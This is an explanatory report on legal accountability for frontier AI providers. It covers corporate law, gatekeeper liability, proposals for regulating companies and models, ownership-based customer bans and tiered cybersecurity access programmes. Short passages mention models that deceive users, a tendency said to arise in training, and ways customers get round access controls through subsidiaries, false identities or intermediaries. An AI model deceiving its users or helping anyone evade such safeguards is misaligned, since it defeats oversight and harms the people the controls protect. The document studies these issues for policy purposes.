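# Provider accountability for frontier AI: how far company law, regulation and liability control access to models

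## Who is the provider of an AI model, and what makes it answerable in law?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training produces the weights, usually over months and on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can then run the model. The company that develops a model and offers it to others is its provider. Provider accountability means the legal duties that arise from the model, which the company owes to regulators, courts and people harmed by the model's use, and which its directors owe to the company itself.

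Provider accountability matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Lawmakers who need a sharper definition mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations in the United States and 10^25 in Europe. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a weakness in this approach, which is that compute is a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk. Many people in AI governance see provider accountability as a way for governments to control access to these models, because governments can issue orders to a company but not to the file of numbers that makes up a model.

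### The path of one request

Suppose a small software firm sells law offices a contract-review tool built on Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic. A paralegal pastes in a lease and asks which clauses are unusual. The tool's server adds instructions that the paralegal never sees, attaches a credential identifying the software firm's account, and sends everything to an API, an interface through which one program calls another. A gateway there checks the credential and the account's quota, then passes the text to machines that hold the model's weights in memory. Those machines compute the reply a fragment at a time and send it back to the tool, and a billing system charges the software firm for the text sent and returned. The software firm and the paralegal receive only the text of the reply, while the weights stay on the machines that run the model.

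Where the software firm opened its account determines who runs the gateway and the machines. Anthropic sells access directly and through two products on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* explains how the two products differ. With Claude Platform on AWS, AWS checks identities and sends the bill, while Anthropic operates the model and processes the prompts. With the older-style product, Amazon Bedrock, AWS does all four tasks.

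| How the software firm gets the model | Who operates the model | Who bills | Who processes the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account with Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, using AWS infrastructure | AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Download of an open-weight model | The software firm, or a host it picks | The host, if there is one | The software firm or its host |

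Bedrock differs from the usual form of hosted access, in which people use a model over the internet while the weights stay on servers the provider controls. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region and copies the provider's software into it after delivery. The provider cannot enter that account, so it sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. A regulator who wanted to know what a Bedrock customer had typed into an Anthropic model would have to ask AWS rather than Anthropic.

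Anthropic has some control over those customers through its contract with AWS. For two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it makes human review a condition of access. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may review them, customers who do not agree to this cannot call the models, and the content never goes to Anthropic. Anthropic also decides which customers qualify for an exemption from retention. In hosted access, then, either the provider controls the servers or a cloud company runs them on terms the provider has helped to set. The second arrangement is common enough to matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest cloud companies may use up to about 5% of the world's AI computing power to run their own APIs on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

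### Provider, host, deployer and user

The European Union's AI Act defines these roles in the most detail, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces its definitions. A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model, whether its own or another's. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the lease example, Anthropic is the provider of the model, the software firm is a downstream provider and the law office is the deployer. The paralegal is a user, a term the Act does not define. Someone who asks Claude about a lease for personal purposes is also a user, but not a deployer. Article 3 does not separately define the cloud host, although on Bedrock the host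 is the only company that sees the traffic.

One company can hold several of these positions. Google develops models, runs a cloud business and puts its models into its own products.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as the provider in less obvious cases. A company that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider, and the repository's owner does not become one. A company that commissions a model from a contractor and then markets it is also the provider. Under the guidelines, offering a model through an API, publishing it for download and copying it onto a customer's machines all count as placing it on the market.

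Modification is harder, because nearly everyone who builds on a model adjusts it somehow. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, far more than a software firm would use to tune its tool on a few thousand leases. When a customer tunes a model through an API, whether the customer or the original provider counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. This guidance is not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines.

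The software firm could instead build its tool on an open-weight model, one whose weights the provider has published for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities in October 2026. Suppose the firm copies GLM-5.3 to its own servers, and some months later customers are found to be using the tool to forge leases. If the tool ran on a direct account with Anthropic, Anthropic could close the account and the tool would stop working that afternoon. Z.ai could take down its download page, but the tool would keep working. Z.ai would still be the provider on the Commission's reading, so a company can remain answerable for a model after losing any practical means of switching it off.

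### What it means to be a registered company

The AI Act's definition of a provider covers individuals, but in practice the provider of a frontier model is a company, and often a group of companies.

A company comes into being when its founders file papers with a public registry. The law then treats it as a person separate from the people who own and run it, a status called legal personality. The company can own property, sign contracts, hold a licence, and sue or be sued in its own name. It has a registered office or agent, with an address where papers from a court or regulator count as delivered even if the company doesn't want them. Its directors make its major decisions, and a court can question them. A court can also order the company to hand over its assets.

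The classic illustration is the 1897 English case *Salomon v Salomon*. A boot-maker had sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of some 20,000 shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords refused to make him pay its creditors. The debts belonged to the company, even though he and the company were, for most practical purposes, the same. Under limited liability, shareholders can ordinarily lose no more than they put in. This also applies when the shareholder is another company, so a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts.

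Anthropic, a frontier provider, gave its legal name as "Anthropic, PBC" when it announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a sale of shares (Anthropic, 2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is an American form of company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reads the public version of the filing as showing about $131 billion on hand. That is far more than most defendants could pay, but he also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the company failed, some of its suppliers would be claiming against the same assets as anyone it had injured. Anthropic also warns in the filing that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO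 Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Once the company's assets and any insurance ran out, limited liability would ordinarily leave injured people with nobody else to collect from.

### Four duties that share one word

People who call for AI companies to be "accountable" may mean any of four duties, and a company can meet one while failing another.

The EU's AI Act imposes disclosure duties on providers. They must, among other things, keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of their training data, and providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. A company that makes all its disclosures on time can still offer the model as before.

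A company has a duty to obey when a court or agency with the legal power orders it specifically to act, for example to cut off a customer, preserve its logs or withdraw a model. The company need not have harmed anyone. If it refuses, it risks fines or the loss of a licence, and its executives may be held in contempt of court.

The duty to pay for harm is owed to the injured person, who has to bring a claim and usually prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. Courts mostly award money, so a landlord who lost money because of a forged lease could win a claim against a provider in full while the forger's account stayed open.

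Directors' duties are the easiest of the four to misunderstand, because directors owe them to their company and generally not to the public. A director must be loyal to the company and take reasonable care over its affairs. If directors fail to do this, the company can sue them, or shareholders can sue on its behalf, but the landlord cannot. A board that honestly and carefully decided to accept a lawful risk to strangers might well have met its duties.

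An order can control access to a model directly. Disclosure changes what outsiders know, while liability and directors' duties change the incentives of the company and its board. Any effect these three have on who can use the model depends on how outsiders, the company or its board respond.

### Why the model cannot answer for itself

None of these duties can fall on the model. The AI Act defines a provider as a person or body, and the provider's duties concern the AI system, which the Act defines as a "machine-based system". There are also practical reasons for this. A model owns nothing, so nobody could collect a judgment against it. It can generate text about its own training, but it faces no penalty if the text is false, and no one could rely on the text as a disclosure. Whoever controls the servers decides whether the model runs, so an order to stop it has to go to them. It is also unclear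 what the defendant would be, because the same weights may be running in thousands of copies at once, some operated by Anthropic and some by AWS.

Companies are artificial legal persons, and a legislature could create another kind for AI models. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the AI Act does not create one. Corporate personality works because there are human directors to question and assets to seize. Somebody would have to supply both for a model, most likely its provider, which would then have a strong incentive to supply as little money as possible and let liability fall on the model.

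### How many companies offer frontier models

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) listed seven frontier models in May 2026, each from a different company: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The selection involves judgement, and another compiler might add or drop a name. The models also date quickly. Sexton listed Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic, which by that autumn was also selling Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

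The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* brief reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Only 8 of them had a model on the OECD's AI Economic Frontier, up from 2 three years earlier. That frontier marks the best performance available at a given price, so a cheap, middling model can be on it and the most capable model may not be. Companies tend to stay on it for only a few months. Because the frontier does not measure capability alone, its count of 8 is close to Sexton's 7 partly by luck, but both counts are below ten. The OECD adds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. The only company on Sexton's list from elsewhere is Mistral, which is French, so most governments that want to hold a frontier provider to account will be dealing with a company registered under another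 country's law.

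## Why would a liable company give governments control over access to a model?

A government that wants to keep some people away from a frontier model can go after those people, who may be numerous, anonymous and abroad. Or it can put pressure on the company that serves them. The case for pressing the company rests on five premises:

1. Few organisations can build a frontier model.
2. Those organisations keep the weights on servers they control.
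3. They can see who uses the model, and can refuse anyone.
4. They have assets and people within reach of a court.
5. The threat of loss therefore changes whom they admit.

A government that wants the model switched off for everyone needs only a legal power to give the order and a company that has to obey. Blocking one kind of user while keeping the model available to everyone else is harder and requires all five.

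### What the premises need in order to hold

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. But a government worries about any model good enough for the misuse it fears, and that model may be well behind the frontier. For example, a middling model can probably forge a lease. For that misuse, the 47 companies that the OECD counted as developing language models matter more than the seven or eight at the top.

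The weights stay on controlled servers only while the company chooses not to publish them and nobody steals them. If the model is offered through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, a government may have to deal with two companies.

Seeing and refusing users requires customer verification, which checks who a customer is, where it is and who owns it. It also requires preventing a refused user from returning under another name or through another company's product, such as the lease-review tool built on Claude.

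A court can influence a company only if the company has something to lose in that court's country. The company also needs enough to lose, because one with $131 billion has the same amount at stake whether it faces a claim for $131 billion or for $1 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award.

Whether the threat of liability changes whom a company admits depends partly on how the expected loss from a customer compares with the profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that each customer brings in $2,000 of profit a year, and that one in a million will cause harm for which a court would make the provider pay $1 billion. The expected loss is $1,000 per customer, so the provider admits them all. If the risk is one in 100,000, the expected loss rises to $10,000, and the provider either turns the whole group away or charges each of them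 far more, although 99,999 of every 100,000 are harmless. The provider will exclude just the harmful customers only if telling them apart costs less than the expected loss.

### Where the argument comes from

Lawyers called this strategy gatekeeper liability long before anyone applied it to AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined it as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can stop a share sale, even if the fraudster is indifferent to punishment.

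*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes Kraakman's distinction between three roles a gatekeeper can play. Whistleblowers alert the authorities, bouncers turn away people who fail a simple test, and chaperones watch and influence a client over a long relationship. An AI provider could play any of these roles. It acts as a bouncer when it rejects an account from a forbidden country, and as a chaperone when it monitors an account's activity from day to day.

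Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu extended the reasoning to national borders in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*. According to a review by Movius (2007), the book mainly argues that governments still regulate the internet by coercing local intermediaries. One of its cases is SeaLand, a former offshore platform whose operators offered web hosting outside any jurisdiction. Gannon recounts in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway* that the operators found they still needed card companies to take payments, and telephone, satellite and internet companies to carry the data, all of which had premises in some country's territory.

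In another case, French plaintiffs sued Yahoo over auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo claimed it could not tell where its visitors were, but the court ruled against it after the plaintiffs showed that new software could locate them. Yahoo, which had assets in France, then removed the auctions for everyone, although, as Movius points out, the judge had asked it to block only French users and the sales were legal in the United States. Pressure on a company can lead it to restrict access well beyond what the government asked for.

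Goldsmith and Wu accept that some users will get round any control, but argue that "government controls need not be perfect to be effective". Movius thinks they dismiss those users too quickly. Who is right depends on the harm the control is meant to prevent. A few skilled people evading a filter may not matter much to a state that wants to hold back a mass political movement, but a single evader might be enough to cause the harm if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

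*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the technical half of the argument for AI. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a system without handing it over. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argues that cloud services suit this better than software on users' own machines, because the developer keeps more control over both use and modification. His aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while still letting people use the safe ones.

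Structured access on its own gives control to the company. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed a role for the state as well. It called for safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce compliance. It considered licensing as one option. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, so the government doesn't have to wait for harm and then sue.

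### When gatekeeper liability works

Zittrain quotes Kraakman's four conditions for requiring a gatekeeper to act. These conditions give different results for hosted and open-weight models.

| Condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Practicable penalties cannot deter the serious misconduct | Depends on the wrongdoer | Depends on the wrongdoer |
| Private incentives to act as gatekeeper are missing or inadequate | Partly met | Met, but the provider can no longer refuse anyone |
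| The gatekeeper can and will prevent misconduct reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and whatever else they can buy | Met only where no comparable model is available | Fails |
| Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost | Partly met | Fails |

Whether penalties deter a wrongdoer has little to do with the model. Ordinary law already reaches a law office that misuses a contract tool, because the office has a licence, a reputation and probably insurance. The case for enlisting the provider is much stronger when the wrongdoer is a criminal gang in a country that will not extradite.

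Providers of hosted models already have some reasons to refuse dangerous customers, including bad publicity and the fear of stricter laws. But these incentives are probably weaker than the public would want, because the customer's payments go to the provider and its partners while most of the harm falls on strangers. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A provider that charges by the amount of text is different, since it earns money from every harmful request it answers.

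For hosted models, reliable prevention is the hardest requirement to meet because it depends on the whole market. Anthropic can refuse a customer every time and still prevent nothing if the customer can open an account with another provider or download an equally useful model. Published models therefore weaken gatekeeping even by companies that have published none. A hosted provider is a reliable gatekeeper only for capabilities that the best downloadable model lacks, and those capabilities change with every release.

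A hosted provider has an advantage in detecting misuse because requests arrive as text that software can scan. But the text does not reveal intent. A request to find the weak points in a piece of code may come from its owner or from a thief. The law can also discourage detection. Zittrain describes two early American cases about defamatory posts. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor, and it escaped liability. In 1995 another court held a rival, Prodigy, to the stricter standard for publishers because it screened its members' posts. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress later overrode the result, but an AI liability rule that punished providers for what they learned from monitoring would give them the same reason to monitor less.

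After a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse customers or scan their requests. The file-sharing company Grokster was in a similar position. It lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain notes that the defeat had no practical effect on how such software was distributed or used. Newer programs had no central service for a court to close. He expected regulators to turn next to the people who wrote the software and ask them for programs that could be recalled. A publisher of weights can act as a gatekeeper only when it decides whether to release them. A rule aimed at that decision would have to shut out every user, including the honest ones.

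Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent people. With a hosted model, they may have their applications refused and their conversations scanned. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who argued that strict liability, a duty to pay without proof of fault, would make online gatekeepers refuse too much. Laidlaw objects that gatekeeper theorists have generally treated people seeking access as possible wrongdoers and given little attention to their rights. A customer whom a company cuts off under its terms of service may be unable to demand reasons or go to court, as they usually could if a government agency had cut them off. *The New Gatekeepers* raises a similar worry about firms that regulators enlist to inspect and punish their business partners through contracts. The arrangement helps regulators who are short of resources, but if they design it badly, it gives firms broad authority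 without accountability.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that holding gatekeepers liable, in addition to the individuals and firms who did wrong, makes sense only where it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. The burden of proof should therefore lie with whoever wants to hold a gatekeeper liable.

### Regulating the company

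A legislature that wants to impose duties on providers needs a trigger, a test that decides which companies the law covers. Most frontier AI proposals have used a property of the model as the trigger, usually training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose entity-based regulation, in which features of the company trigger the rules. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

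Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Spending counts if it goes toward models trained on large and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human thinking. Legislators could change the dollar figure, count only spending on computing power, or combine several tests. The paper also describes a hybrid, in which the law covers a company once it has trained a single model with 10^26 operations or $100 million worth of compute, and the duties then extend to all its risky activities. They think the hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the defects of model-based rules.

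They illustrate those defects with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also improve when they get more computing power while answering, which a threshold based on training compute does not count.

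Even measuring training compute is difficult, because legislators would have to decide whether to include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or used on a run that failed and had to restart. States could decide differently, and companies would have a reason to design their training to stay just under the threshold. If a law instead named dangerous capabilities, a company could stay outside it by not looking for them.

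Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine two models that are harmless separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI company is more like a bank than a drug maker, since jailbreaks and other attacks on its systems keep changing after release. American regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Bank regulators supervise the whole company because a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

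The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They add that a sham would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. That seems right for the American companies they have in mind. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary if that happened, but they admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

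The proposal solves only part of the access problem. It identifies which companies a government should regulate but deliberately leaves their duties open, with options ranging from periodic disclosure to licensing and constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. None of the duties it lists specifically requires a company to refuse certain customers, although a legislature could add one that does. High spending is also a poor guide to which companies can control access. The statute would cover a company that spends $5 billion a year and publishes all its models' weights, even though that company could not refuse anyone access.

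### Registering the model

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) focuses on the model itself. It starts from the premise that governments cannot regulate models without information about them, and that most of what outsiders know about frontier models is what the companies have chosen to tell them. American law requires cars, pesticides and medical devices to be registered, but for AI models it requires only the ordinary business registration of the companies that make them.

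Under the scheme she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, a developer would have to register its most advanced models before deploying them in a country. It would confidentially tell the government each model's size, the compute and data used in training, the sources of the data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test or meet any standard.

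Registration would be enforced mainly through commercial buyers, who would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. If the government learned of a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that software might need to check the registration at every API call. In the lease example, the software firm's server would confirm that Claude was still registered each time a paralegal pasted in a lease.

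This removes the premise that the provider must have assets or staff within the government's reach, one of the five, because the government can instead penalise buyers on its own territory. Goldsmith and Wu's point about local intermediaries applies here too, and Hadfield presents the reach over foreign developers as an advantage. But the switch stops all lawful commercial use of a model, so it cannot exclude a single dangerous customer, and people who intend to commit a crime are unlikely to check whether a model is registered.

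A register of models also needs a rule for when a modified model becomes a new one. Nobody has a good rule for this, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about disclosure. Providers adjust their models constantly. If every adjustment requires registration, the system will be overloaded, and if few do, the entries will soon be out of date.

Open-weight models are the other difficulty. Hadfield does not decide whether a business that downloads one for internal use should have to check the register. She adds that open-weight models currently fall outside the frontier because they are considerably smaller than OpenAI's GPT-4. That looks out of date, since Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 included one from DeepSeek, whose models Hadfield describes as truly open-sourced.

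Hadfield proposes a separate register for AI agents, systems that carry out plans with little supervision, for example by placing orders or signing contracts. If the law held users or developers liable for an agent's actions, each agent would need a public link to an accountable person or business, so that anyone with a claim would know where to send legal papers. She thinks the law may eventually let agents sue and be sued directly, in which case they would need their own assets or insurance.

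### The case for regulating uses instead

Many people reject the idea of holding developers liable for how others use their models. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay published by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, points out that no single law governs how people build computers, but someone who commits a crime with one is liable for it. The firm has a financial interest in the question because it invests in AI companies, but the argument is old and has support elsewhere. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who says a model's creator can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser or word processor can. If creators were liable anyway, Howard argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools. He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare,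 criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

The Italian site AI-Radar sets out an approach in which duties rise with the risk of each deployment. It regards controls on models as futile because released models cost almost nothing to copy, so the rules penalise companies that comply while others evade them. That is a good objection to controls on models already in circulation, but it does not apply to a model whose weights have never left the provider's servers.

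*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes an objection that does apply to hosted models. It argues that nobody can make a general-purpose device incapable of harm, so the only way to guarantee that people will not misuse a model is to deny them direct use of it and confine them to a narrow, tightly controlled service such as ChatGPT. Shevlane recommends much the same arrangement as a safety measure. The essay warns that regulation would make it compulsory, leaving full use of the most capable models to the companies that run them. Although the essay and Shevlane agree about how control works, they disagree about whether anyone should have so much of it.

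Regulating how models are used mostly means regulating deployers, who often know more about a particular use than providers do. If a paralegal asks Claude to change the landlord's name in a lease, Anthropic sees only the request and the text around it, while the law office knows who its client is and whether the building has a new owner. The law office can detect an improper change far more easily, so on Kraakman's own test it would be the better gatekeeper for this kind of misconduct.

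Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that duties on deployers can cost more than duties on a few large companies, because many more people have to comply. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, banking or other services. They say that the bill, read literally, might have required an employer to write an impact assessment for advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. A more narrowly drafted law could avoid this problem.

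Their other reply is harder to address through drafting. Some of the risks that worry them most, such as a model that deceives its users, arise during training, and a deployer can do little to detect them. Although the law office can check whether a client owns a building, it cannot inspect Claude's weights for a tendency to deceive.

Relying on the deployer also assumes that the deployer is honest, or at least has something to lose. A gang that opens its own account and builds its own tool is the deployer, and it will not report itself. The company hosting a model can still close the gang's account, but if the gang has downloaded the weights, regulators have to find the gang itself.

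## How do providers decide who may use a model, and how well can they enforce it?

Closing a gang's account works only if the provider can tell which account belongs to the gang and can stop it from opening another. Providers' terms of service forbid certain uses and limit the countries where the model is offered. Paying customers must supply an email address and billing details, which tie the account to a card or a company. Software scans the account's requests, the model declines some of them, and staff can suspend the account. Most of these rules are contract terms that the provider writes itself. It can change them in a day, but the strongest penalty it can usually impose for breaking them is to cut off the customer's access.

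Some customers now also have to prove who they are. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check, usually in under five minutes. Anthropic may then ban the account if, for example, the user opened it from an unsupported location, repeatedly broke the usage policy or is under 18. Users who think the ban was a mistake can appeal through a form.

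A passport shows who is typing, but not who owns the company they work for.

### The ownership test

Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude in China and other unsupported regions. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from those regions kept getting access to its services, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 it therefore barred any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

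Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns all of a software firm in Berlin. The Beijing company indirectly owns 60% of the Berlin firm, so the firm is not allowed to use Claude, even if all its employees are German. If the Beijing stake were 40%, the firm would pass the 50% test but might still fail the broader test of control, because 40% can be enough to control a company when many small shareholders hold the rest.

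The announcement does not explain how to calculate indirect ownership through a longer chain. If the Beijing company owned 60% of the Singapore company, and the Singapore company owned 60% of the Berlin firm, multiplying the stakes would give 36%. Yet the Beijing company could outvote the other owners at both levels. The wording about control would probably cover the Berlin firm, but a clerk who checked only the percentage might approve it.

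Anthropic argues that the law in places like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worries that these companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. A commentator quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping their owners get around controls on American technology.

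To apply the rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns each customer. Some countries don't publish the names of a company's shareholders, and a stake can change hands after the account opens. The rule also depends on customers telling the truth, and false identities weaken any check of this kind. So do intermediaries with acceptable owners, because the provider sees the intermediary and not the person using the model.

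### One model sold as two products

For the most dangerous functions, providers rely less on a single decision at sign-up. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), the company at first considered the model too dangerous to release. In April 2026 Anthropic instead offered it to a selected group under the name Project Glasswing. The named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

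In June the company added about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement does not list.

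Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need such capabilities. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release these capabilities generally. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, programs that check what passes through the model for dangerous content. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when someone asked Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's chatbot passed the question to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. AWS (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the classifiers, available only to customers who already had Mythos Preview.

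What a customer can do with the model therefore depends on the account's permissions. Gatekeeping this way loses the provider much less business than in the earlier example, where it had to turn away 99,999 harmless customers to avoid one dangerous one. Anthropic can sell contract review to all of them and withhold help with hacking until a customer shows why they need it.

Anthropic has kept this split in later versions, apart from an interruption in the summer, when a US government order suspended access to both models. The public version seems to perform only slightly worse on ordinary work. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity, it reports only the Mythos score.

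### What a security team has to show

Security teams outside Glasswing can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. In the table below, red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | What Anthropic then allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of their security work, and basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether a reported flaw is real |
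| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Stricter account security, background checks, and evidence of a record in security testing | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack tools |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and an account of what the tier below prevents them from doing | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks |

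Even the highest tier excludes mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference. Biology safeguards also stay in place, because the programme changes only the cyber safeguards.

Red Team Access has fairly demanding evidence requirements. An established testing firm can use a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. Much of this evidence comes from third parties and takes time to build up, so it is harder to fake than a statement of good intentions. The provider relies more on trust for security controls, since applicants attest that they have them.

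Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although Red Team decisions have been taking longer because of demand. It sets no target time for Specialized Access and reviews every application for it with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

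### OpenAI's Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in August. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer blocks on security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, for teams whose authorised work includes developing attacks. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

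Applicants may have to verify their identity and describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they want to do. Approved users also make legal attestations, and since September individual accounts have needed a hardware security key, a small device that users must have with them to log in. According to OpenAI's help page, buying a contract does not guarantee access. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives it wide discretion. A small testing firm could work out in advance whether it met most of Anthropic's published conditions, but would struggle to do so for Daybreak.

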